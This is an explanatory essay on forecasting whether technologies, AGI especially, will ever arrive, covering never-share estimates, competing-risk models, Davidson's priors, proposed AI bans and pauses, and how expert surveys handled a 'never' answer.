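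Whether flying cars ever arrived depends on the definition. Moulton Taylor's Aerocar, which drove on roads and flew with its wings attached, first flew in 1949, and the US authorities certified it in 1956. Taylor built only a handful. A prediction that somebody would make a flying car came true more than seventy years ago, but a prediction that ordinary people would commute in one still has not.

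### Two never rates from one list

In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, and that more than 55 to 60 of the innovations had not occurred by the end of the century. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, examined the same book and found Albright's method reasonable.

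Suppose that exactly 57 innovations were missing at the end of 2000. Counting every missing innovation as never gives a never rate of 57%.

The other way is to treat the 57 innovations as censored after 33 years. An assessor can then assume a never share and calculate the hazard at which 43 of the remaining innovations would arrive on time. With a never share of zero, the hazard is −ln(0.57) / 33, or 1.7% a year. With a never share of 30%, 43 of the 70 innovations that can arrive did, so the hazard is −ln(27/70) / 33, or 2.9% a year.

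| Never share | Yearly hazard for the rest | Arrivals by 2000 | Expected arrivals, 2001–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% | 43 | 20 |
| 30% | 2.9% | 43 | 14 |
| 50% | 6.0% | 43 | 6 |
| 57% | so high that all had arrived | 43 | 0 |

All four rows fit the count for 2000 exactly, so the list is consistent with a never rate anywhere from 0% to 57%. Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" doesn't narrow this range, because it referred only to arrival by a deadline.

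Rating the same list again now and counting how many of the 57 have arrived since 2000 would narrow the range, as the last column shows. Chance alone would move the count by about four in either direction, so it would hardly distinguish a never share of 0% from one of 30%, but it would distinguish both from 50%. A low count could mean that the remaining innovations will never arrive or only that they are slow, like households that haven't yet tried a cereal.

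The share of predicted technologies that never arrive probably also differs between fields. In Albright's review, forecasts about computers and communications did much better than the others. Albright advises forecasters to look for technologies whose capabilities keep rising while their costs fall, because cheaper innovation lets more people contribute. A forecaster who thinks AI is such a technology has a reason to assume a lower chance of "never" than the rate for the whole list.

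### Perpetual motion and mathematics

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or methods of trisecting an angle. It was right about both, though the reasons accepted today came decades later. Wantzel proved in 1837 that not every angle can be trisected with compass and straightedge, and physicists worked out the conservation of energy in the 1840s. A physical law rests on observation and could in principle have exceptions, but a mathematical proof leaves no such doubt, and the date it settled the question is usually on record.

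In 1859 Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof the next day (Lean community blog, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Anyone who estimated in 2025 how many famous conjectures would never be settled, and counted all the open ones, would have included this one, which had been open for 166 years.

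Two other old conjectures turned out to be false in the same year. In 1946 Paul Erdős had proposed a limit on how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, as the news site The Decoder reported. By July a counterexample found with an Anthropic model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial maps from 1939, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao discusses it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Forecasters who had been asking when mathematicians would prove these conjectures learned in 2026 that it would never happen.

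For forecasts of when somebody would *settle* the same conjectures, the event happened on that date. Such an event may also never happen. By 1963, Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen had together shown that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets.

Because refutations have dates, mathematics offers a way to estimate the never share without guessing about the open cases. Suppose mathematicians prove open conjectures at a rate of a per year and refute them at a rate of b. The share that nobody will ever prove is then

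π = b / (a + b).

If a quarter of the conjectures settled so far turned out false, the formula gives a never share of 25% for "will be proved", however many are still open. It assumes that the open conjectures resemble the settled ones, but they may not, since a false conjecture with a simple counterexample doesn't stay open for long. Both conjectures refuted in 2026 had been open for at least 80 years.

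*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) cites a study by the research group AI Impacts of notable mathematical conjectures that the group had not picked for their difficulty. An open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year. At that rate, 37% of conjectures would still be open after 167 years, so it is unremarkable that the Riemann hypothesis has stayed open that long.

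The rate also did well on the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. It predicts about one solution over the next 25 years, and there was one, Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems helped settle at least two more within three months, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. At the old rate, the chance of even one solution in three months is about 1%. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI alone released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. A historical rate holds only while people search in roughly the same way, so a conjecture that looked permanently stuck at the old rate may not be.

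### Which predictions end up in the sample

Every list of predictions has already been filtered by somebody. The RAND weapons panel suggested 58 future weapon systems, but 26 were dropped because most of the panel thought them infeasible or useless. Those 26 were the least likely to ever arrive, so the share of the remaining 32 that never arrived would underestimate the share for all 58.

Lists written afterwards have a worse problem, because they leave out predictions that everybody has forgotten, and failed predictions are easier to forget than successful ones. *Welcome to the Future*, a blog post, repeats the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's list of 18 inventions that people had long expected. Eight plainly exist, including cars, submarines and telephones, and six plainly don't, including teleportation and conversation with the dead. But Clarke chose them in the 1960s, when he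 could already see which had come true, and he couldn't include any that had been forgotten.

Vague wording adds to the uncertainty. Gordon and Helmer concede that many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous, and six of the 31 science items remain hard to classify 62 years later. If every item that has not yet arrived counts as never arriving, the never rate is 45% when those six are classified as having arrived and 65% when they are not.

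The choice of reference class matters at least as much. AGI can be classed with long-standing dreams such as flight, research goals such as fusion, or the computing technologies that did well in Albright's review. Forecasters can each pick a class that fits their hunch, and no rule determines which is correct. It is probably more honest to use several classes and show how much the resulting forecasts differ.

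### Davidson's priors for AGI

Davidson tried this for AGI in 2021, in a report for Open Philanthropy. He asked what chance of AGI someone should have assigned if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that it had not yet produced AGI. In the simplest version, each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success.

The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1 / (n + 2). With 64 failed years by 2020, this gives AGI a 20% chance by 2036. But the rule also implies that the researchers of 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in their first year, which is absurd. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/N, taken from history. In his preferred version, the chance after n failed years is

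1 / (N + n).

He considers four reference classes for N.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; about 1/300 as a conservative estimate, 1/50 as an optimistic one | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
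| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The data are best for mathematical conjectures, but Davidson doubts that solving one is much like building AGI. His best guess for the first-trial probability is 1/300, perhaps higher, which gives a 25% chance of success in the first century of research and a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's guide to the method, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability. Counting research effort and computing power instead of years as trials raises the chance of AGI. Davidson's central estimate, averaged over all these versions, was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

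None of these figures by itself provides a never share. A hazard of 1 / (300 + n), like the earlier example of 1 / (25 + t), adds up without limit, so it implies that AGI will eventually arrive. The most influential reference class can't provide a never share either, because it contains only *feasible* technologies. Davidson notes that this class is biased towards successful fields and tries to correct for that in his conservative estimate, but the correction only delays the predicted arrival.

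Davidson treats the possibility that AGI is impossible as a separate hypothesis with its own starting weight. The weight is 10% in his central and high estimates and 20% in his low one, and he says he chose these weights "using intuition". How fast the weight then grows depends on history, because each failure to build AGI favors the hypothesis that predicted failure over those that gave success a chance.

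The weight on "impossible" grows slowly. In the version with calendar years, a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a 10% initial weight on "impossible", the 64 failed years up to 2020 had a probability of 299/363, or 82%, under the other hypothesis. The weight on "impossible" therefore rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.82), or about 12%. After a thousand failed years it would be only 33%. The chance of never climbs much faster in Forecast A because A, unlike Davidson's rule, hardly allows for very late arrivals.

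For the same reason, most of the 80% probability that Davidson gives to no AGI by 2100 is for AGI arriving later. The AI panel of spring 2026 gave the opposite odds, but its probability that AGI never arrives could be as large as Davidson's or larger. The two forecasts differ mainly in how soon AGI would arrive. Davidson's forecast, now five years old, deliberately left out any evidence of how capable AI systems had become.

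Epoch AI observes that allowing for impossibility has little effect on the final numbers, and this is true up to 2036. In the simple version above, raising the weight on "impossible" from 10% to 20% lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 3.7% to 3.2%, but it doubles the initial chance that AGI never arrives. Until 2036, the half-point difference is the only basis for testing which weight is better.

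## Breaking the never share into its causes

Davidson's 10% weight covers only the possibility that AGI is impossible. Catastrophe could also keep it from ever arriving. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 forum post, argues that today's methods won't produce AGI but still grants that "everything will be solved eventually, barring catastrophe".

A short calculation seems to support this. If people never stop trying and the hazard never drops below a fixed positive level c, the chance that the event has not happened by time t is at most e^(−ct), which shrinks to zero as t grows. If c is 0.1% a year, that chance is at most 37% after a thousand years and less than 0.005% after ten thousand.

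The argument is valid, so a forecaster with a never share above zero has to reject one of its premises. The event may be impossible, in which case the hazard was always zero. Something may permanently end the attempts. Or people may keep trying while the hazard falls toward zero.

### Testing the premises

An event can be possible every year even if its hazard has no floor above zero. Suppose the hazard starts at 5% a year and halves every ten years, perhaps because researchers try the most promising ideas first. The hazard then totals only 0.72 over the whole future, so the never share is e^(−0.72), or 49%. An event can also be certain to happen eventually without a floor, as with Davidson's hazard of 1 / (N + n), because that hazard falls toward zero slowly enough that its total is infinite.

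The calculation requires the chance of success to stay above c after any number of failures. Someone who would begin to suspect, after a thousand failures, that the thing can't be done doesn't accept that requirement. The attempts don't have to be independent.

The same calculation undermines the premise that attempts go on forever. If the yearly risk of human extinction also stays above some fixed positive level, then extinction is certain too, and the event happens only if it comes before extinction.

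### A race between arrival and a block

Statisticians call this situation competing risks. Let X be the time at which the race ends, either because the event arrives or because something blocks it permanently. The cause-specific hazard of arrival, h_a(t), is the yearly rate of arrival at time t among futures in which neither has happened yet:

h_a(t) = the limit, as Δ shrinks to zero, of P(t ≤ X < t + Δ and the event arrives | X ≥ t) / Δ.

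The hazard of a block, h_b(t), has the same form. The chance that neither has happened by time t depends on the sum of the two:

G(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h_a(u) + h_b(u)] du).

For the event to arrive at time u, the race must still be open at u, and so the chance that it has arrived by time t is

F_a(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h_a(u) G(u) du.

This is the cumulative incidence function. It is a defective distribution because it levels off below 1, at the probability that the event happens before a competing event prevents it. The difference from 1 is the never share. Silpa and colleagues use the same functions for their HIV patients.

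With constant hazards a and b, the integral gives

F_a(t) = a / (a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t)).

If an event has an arrival hazard of 5% a year and a blocking hazard of 1.25% a year, the probability that it happens before it is blocked is 5 / 6.25 = 80%, so the never share is 20%. The chance that it happens within ten years is 0.8 × (1 − e^(−0.625)), or 37%.

Forecast A has the same never share and the same 5% hazard as the race, but it gives only a 31.5% chance of arrival in the first ten years. In A, a fifth of the futures have no chance of arrival from day one, whereas in the race every future starts with a chance and some lose it later. The race can also be written as a mixture in which, given that the event arrives, its date follows a constant hazard of 6.25%. The mean wait is then 16 years instead of 20, because the event arrives only if it comes before the block, and early dates are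 more likely to do so.

### What quiet years do now

In Forecast A, every year without the event raises the chance that it will never happen, but in the race that chance stays constant. If neither arrival nor a block has occurred after fifty years, the hazards are still 5% and 1.25%, so the never share is still 20%.

The table adds a third forecast that splits its 20% never share evenly, with 10% from the chance that the event is impossible and the other 10% from a blocking hazard of 0.625% a year.

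| Years with neither arrival nor block | Never share if impossibility is the only reason (A) | Never share if a block is the only reason | Never share if half comes from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 29% | 20% | 25% |
| 50 | 75% | 20% | 62% |
| 100 | 97% | 20% | 95% |

Two people who both say "20% never" today could therefore disagree by 55 percentage points in fifty years, even after watching the same events. To update a never share, a forecaster has to know which causes it came from.

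The constant 20% also assumes that people can see whether a block has happened. Extinction meets this condition, since anyone asking the question knows it hasn't occurred. A law that everybody thinks is temporary might not meet it. If the event hasn't happened and a forecaster can't tell whether a block is already in place, they should raise the never share from 20% to 32% after ten years and to 85% after fifty.

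### With and without the competing risk

If the block could not happen and the arrival hazard stayed at 5%, the chance of arrival within ten years would be 39%, compared with 37% when the block is possible. The gap widens with time. At fifty years the chances are 92% without the possibility of a block and 76% with it, and in the long run they are 100% and 80%.

Phrases such as "barring catastrophe" can refer to more than one of these numbers.

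| What the forecaster might mean | Chance of arrival by year 10 |
|---|---|
| The event arrives, and a block could have prevented it | 37.2% |
| The event arrives in a world where no block can happen | 39.3% |
| The event arrives, given that no block came first in those ten years | 41.0% |
| The event arrives by then, given that it ever arrives | 46.5% |

The 39.3% depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with data. In 1975 the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved that records of which event came first, and when, cannot show whether the two risks are linked. For any model in which they are linked, a model with independent risks produces exactly the same records.

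Suppose AI research reaches a crisis at a rate of 6.25% a year. Four times out of five AGI follows immediately, and otherwise governments shut the research down forever. The records would look just like those of the independent race. But if governments lost the power to shut research down, every crisis would end in AGI, and the chance of arrival within ten years would be 46.5%. If governments instead only shut down research that was going to fail anyway, taking away their power would leave the chance at 37.2%.

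Without an assumption about the link, the answer could be anywhere from 37.2% to 46.5% at ten years, and from 80% to 100% in the long run. Forecasters of AGI have only one history to observe, and even thousands of parallel histories would not narrow these ranges.

Silpa and colleagues assume that their causes are independent, so they multiply the never shares for death and for loss of contact to get the share of patients who will have neither. In technology forecasting, the same multiplication applies to the routes to a technology, not to the things that could block it. An obstacle to one route leaves the others open, while extinction closes them all. If a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that scaling up language models never produces AGI, and a 25% chance that every other approach fails forever, the never share is 20% if the two are independent.

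### Impossibility, and definitions nobody can meet

Human brains show that matter can do human-level mental work, so AGI can only be impossible in some narrower sense. People may be unable to design such a machine, or a working machine may always cost too much. Because the 2026 panel set a cap on running costs, cost alone could make the answer "never".

Doubts about current methods are much more common than doubts about AGI itself. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up language models was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. The poll dates from early 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. The question also covered only one route to AGI, so the answers don't give a never share.

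Some forecasters do have reasons to think an event might be strictly impossible. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) collects arguments from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts discussed long-term risks in teams. One argument for late arrival of AGI was that people may live in a simulation in which they can't build it. It is hard to see what evidence would change anyone's probability for that.

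A question's wording can be a separate cause of "never." The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Unless such a question names a successor, it can become impossible to satisfy for reasons unrelated to AI, such as his death. The 2026 panel counts only commercially available systems, so if a law let companies build AGI but permanently banned them from selling it, the answer would stay "no" even though AGI existed.

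Davidson's intuitive 10% remains the clearest published estimate of the probability that AGI is impossible. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the results omits the panel's answers. In any case, a factor that blocks AGI until 2040 might not block it afterwards.

### Extinction or collapse

The panel's estimates of catastrophic risk are more useful here, though they should be interpreted with care. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as any event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 from any cause, and a 10% chance of one caused by AI.

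Those figures say little about the never share of AGI. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, so AGI has more or less arrived, and a later catastrophe can't prevent it. The slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, is the relevant one. There the median expert gave 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and attributed roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. Together these suggest a total of about 7%, of which about 5% comes from other sources. (The calculation is rough, because it combines medians of different answers.)

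A 5% chance by 2100 is a hazard of about 0.07% a year. Most such catastrophes would not end AI research forever, since the death of a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people. The next table shows the never share if all of these catastrophes ended AI research forever, and if one in ten did.

| Arrival hazard per year | Never share if every catastrophe is terminal | Never share if one in ten is |
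|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.05% | 58% | 12% |

Extinction from other causes hardly affects the never share for anyone who expects AGI within a few decades, but it matters a lot for someone who holds the slow part of Forecast B. The 1.25% blocking hazard in the worked example would be far too high if it covered only catastrophes, because it implies a 60% chance of a terminal catastrophe by 2100 if AGI has not come first.

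### Bans and pauses

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to permanently ban very advanced AI. Sanders's office had announced it on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills with the same aim in the US and the UK.

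The American bill contains a ban and a pause, which affect a forecast differently. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

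*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The panel's definition of AGI requires outperforming most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, so AGI would probably fall under either wording. An effective ban on superintelligence would therefore also block AGI.

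Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, whose term ends in January 2027. If it hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. A US law would also leave other countries free to continue developing superintelligence, so the bill directs the US government to seek international agreements against it anywhere in the world.

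Most other proposals from 2026 are for delay. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They wanted the option to "buy time". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the latest proposal from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, includes a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI.

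A pause that ends on a condition instead of a date may last longer than its sponsors intend. Another Sanders bill would stop the construction of data centres until Congress passes laws that, among other things, prevent job displacement and keep data centres from raising electricity prices. Gizmodo judged the bill's chances of passing slim. If it passed but Congress never passed those laws, the moratorium would never end.

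A later government can repeal even a ban that was declared permanent. Suppose AGI would arrive at a rate of 5% a year while research is legal, and a worldwide ban begins at a rate of 1.25% a year. If no ban is ever lifted, this is the race described earlier. Suppose instead that each ban has a 2% chance of repeal every year, so it lasts 50 years on average, and a new ban can follow.

| Years from now | AGI has arrived: no bans | AGI has arrived: bans last 50 years on average | AGI has arrived: bans never end |
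|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.3% | 37.3% | 37.2% |
| 50 | 91.8% | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| Ever | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Whether bans end makes almost no difference for the first ten years, but in the long run it determines whether there is a never share at all. A temporary ban can add to the never share only through the terminal risk during the ban. At a terminal risk of 0.007% a year, a 50-year ban would add about a third of a percentage point.

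The panel's median expert thought there was a 25% chance by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034, that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of some AI system on safety grounds. These figures don't estimate the chance of a lasting ban, because a government could restrict one model and approve the next. Panelists who expected a later date argued that companies' voluntary restraint takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

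Forecasts that assume no slowdown have become harder to use since September. In spring 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel gave a range of 2028 to 2050 for artificial superintelligence, with a median of 2039, assuming no catastrophe and no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies. The biggest companies now favour slowing down, so a reader who wants an unconditional date has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

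### Loss of interest or funding

AI research depends on funding that could disappear, and a crash could delay AGI by years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panelists describe the high valuations and rapid data centre construction as a bubble, while others expect AI agents to bring companies much more revenue without more staff.

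A crash would prevent AGI forever only if permanent neglect followed. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and it came back both times. The hazard that halves every ten years has a never share of 49%, but that share drops to zero if the halving stops once the hazard reaches 0.1% a year, because a few enthusiasts always carry on. A forecaster who names loss of interest as a cause therefore has to explain why no later generation would resume the work. One possible reason is that specialised systems do everything people want and nobody needs a general one.

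### Older estimates that multiplied many factors

The best-known decomposition of this kind is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023). They listed ten things that would all have to go right by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had gone right. Five concerned technology: 60% for the necessary algorithms, 40% for a way to make AGI learn faster than humans, 16% for low enough running costs, 60% for cheap, good robots, and 46% for a huge expansion of chips and power. The other five were the chances of avoiding different derailments.

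| Source of derailment | Chance of avoiding it by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself | 90% |
| War | 70% |
| Pandemics | 90% |
| Severe depressions | 95% |

The product of all ten probabilities is 0.4%. The probability of avoiding every derailment is 38%, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it more likely than not that a derailment would prevent transformative AGI by 2043. Each derailment is a delay. A war that set chip production back fifteen years could make AGI miss the deadline without changing the chance that it ever arrives. War might not delay it at all, since several teams in the 2022 tournament argued that wars could start an AI arms race.

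Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is correct if each is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, which is how Allyn-Feuer and Sanders intended the factors in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. One commenter on the post asked what the 60% for algorithms referred to, since later factors seemed to count the same difficulties again. Another objected that only independent probabilities can be multiplied, and that many of these factors are correlated, such as low running costs and mass production of chips. Independence isn't required, but people find it hard to imagine fully that five difficult things have already succeeded and then judge the sixth. If two steps each have a 50% chance on their own, and the second succeeds 80% of the time when the first does, their joint chance is 40%, while multiplying the separate chances gives 25%.

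Small errors also compound. If each of ten conditional probabilities is 10% below its correct value, their product is 35% of what it should be. Some factors may not be necessary. The 2026 panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so AGI in that sense doesn't require robots.

A never share built from a long list of causes tends to be too high. Ten independent causes with a 5% chance each give a total of about 40%, and the total rises every time someone thinks of another. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found in the 1990s that people tend to give a category a higher total probability when they judge its parts one by one.

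A smaller decomposition comes from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records. In 2022 they gave an 81% chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2100 "barring pre-TAI catastrophe". They also gave a 73% chance of AGI by 2100 without that condition. If the two terms meant the same thing, these forecasts would imply about a 10% chance that a catastrophe comes first. The definitions were similar but not identical, so some of the eight-point gap may come from the wording. Members' forecasts ranged from 45% to 99.5% with the condition and from 45% to 80% without it, so members disagreed by much more than the gap.

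### Adding up a short list

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by using a short list of permanent causes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. If it is possible, suppose the hazard is 0.007% a year for terminal catastrophes and 0.1% a year for bans that are never lifted, which gives about a 7% chance of such a ban by 2100 if AGI has not arrived. Only the catastrophe figure draws on a survey, and it also relies on a guess that one in ten catastrophes is terminal.

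| Arrival hazard if possible | Impossible | Terminal catastrophe first | Lasting ban first | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 10% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 1% a year | 10% | 0.6% | 8.1% | 18.7% |
| 0.2% a year | 10% | 2.1% | 29.3% | 41.4% |

With a 5% arrival hazard, a 20% never share would require a total blocking hazard of 0.625% a year, which means a 37% chance of a permanent block by 2100 if AGI has not come first. Anyone who forecasts both a 20% never share and early dates must therefore think either that a permanent block is quite likely or that AGI has a good chance of being impossible.

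The table also implies that the never share should fall when a forecaster expects the event sooner, because blocks then have less time to happen. Between 2022 and 2026, superforecasters' estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 roughly doubled, from 20.5% in the tournament to a little over 40% on the panel, while their estimate of the chance of no AGI by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%. Different people answered differently worded questions, so the comparison is loose. But if expected dates have moved this much, most of the remaining 20% should come from impossibility or from the definition, since those don't depend on how fast the work goes.

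## Asking experts for the chance that AGI is never built

For more than fifty years, researchers have asked experts when human-level AI will arrive. How they asked has often greatly affected the answers, and some surveys gave respondents no way to say that it might never arrive.

In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 computer scientists on how long it would take before computers showed intelligence at an adult human level. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists the five points on his graph: 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. If these are shares of the respondents, they add up to 62%, and Michie's account is too brief to show whether the other 38% thought it would never happen or didn't answer.

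### "Never" as one box among several

In 2006, the AI@50 conference at Dartmouth College marked 50 years since the workshop that founded the field. The organisers asked the audience multiple-choice questions, two of which had the same five answer options. The organisers never published the results, but they gave them to Müller and Bostrom.

| Earliest date | Machines simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence" (123 answers) | People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought (110 answers) |
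|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 5% | 11% |
| 11 to 25 years | 2% | 14% |
| 26 to 50 years | 11% | 22% |
| More than 50 years | 41% | 40% |
| Never | 41% | 14% |

The audience answered both questions on the same day, yet 41% chose "never" on one and 14% on the other. The phrase "every other aspect" probably explains part of the difference, because someone who expects machines to do all paid work but never to have a sense of humour has to choose "never".

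Reading the 41% as a probability would be a mistake. Suppose an expert gives AGI a 30% chance of never arriving and, if it does arrive, a hazard of 2% a year. The five boxes then have probabilities of 13%, 15%, 17%, 26% and 30%. If the expert ticks the most likely box, the answer is "never", although the expert thinks AGI will probably arrive. If the expert instead ticks the box in which the chance that AGI has arrived passes 50%, which happens after about 63 years, the answer is "more than 50 years". Somebody who holds Forecast A would tick one of the two earliest boxes under either reading, so the results would not show the 20% chance that person gives to "never".

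Wide answer ranges also lose information about dates. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni later surveyed 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about superintelligence. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) lists the four answers he offered: within 10 years, 10 to 25 years, more than 25 years, and never. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2050 had to choose "more than 25 years", as did one who expected it in 3000.

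### A "never" box beside the year

Müller and Bostrom used a more informative design in their 2012–2013 survey. They invited about 550 people, including the 100 most cited authors in AI, and received 170 responses. The largest group, 72 people who had attended AGI conferences, tended to give earlier dates than the others. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" existed, meaning a system that equals or beats an ordinary person in most professions. For each probability, they could pick any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

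Ticking this box at the 90% level means that the chance of arrival never reaches 90%, so the never share must be above 10%. Ticking it at the 50% level means that the never share must be above 50%. Someone holding Forecast A would answer 3 years, 20 years and "never". Of the 170 respondents, 2 (1.2%), 7 (4.1%) and 28 (16.5%) ticked the box at the three levels. If everyone answered consistently, the ticks group respondents by the size of their never shares.

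| Levels at which the person ticked "never" | People | Never share this implies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 142 | 10% or less |
| 90% only | 21 | Between 10% and 50% |
| 50% and 90% | 5 | Between 50% and 90% |
| All three | 2 | More than 90% |

The average chance the group gave to AGI never being built was therefore between 4% and 18%, and the median was at most 10%. The survey's published results don't include these figures, because Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages.

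Leaving out the "never" answers affects the late dates most. The reported median for the 90% level is 2075, based on the 142 dated answers. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median of all 170 answers falls between the 85th and 86th, at about the 60th percentile of the dated ones. Müller and Bostrom don't give the year at that percentile, but it can't be earlier than 2075. At the 50% level, only seven people answered "never", so the median moves to about the 52nd percentile of the dated answers and the well-known 2040 figure hardly changes.

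An average of the years can't be corrected this way, because a single "never" makes it infinite. Even without the "never" answers, the average 90% date was 2183, more than a century after the median.

The respondents were not entirely consistent either. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom had them pick from a list the approaches that might contribute most to such a machine. About 30 people, or 17.8%, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who meant this literally should have ticked "never" at all three levels, but only two people did. Some of the others may have meant only the methods listed, which suggests that a survey shouldn't rely on a side question to find out who thinks the event is impossible.

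### Surveys with no place for "never"

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, which ran them in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of those who got the question gave the number of years until its chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave its chance within 10, 20 and 40 years, and neither group could answer "never".

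AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains how the group turned these answers into one forecast. The analysts fitted a gamma curve, a standard two-parameter distribution for waiting times, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. They had used the same method since the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Every gamma curve approaches 100% over time, so the method sets each respondent's chance that AGI is never built to zero, whatever they believe.

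Forecast A shows how much doubt can be lost this way. Someone who holds it would give AGI a 31% chance of arriving within 10 years, 51% within 20 and 69% within 40. The best-fitting gamma curve comes within about 1.5 percentage points of all three answers. But it leaves out A's 20% chance that AGI is never built, so it gives arrival a 93% chance within a century and more than 99% within two, where A gives 79% and 80%.

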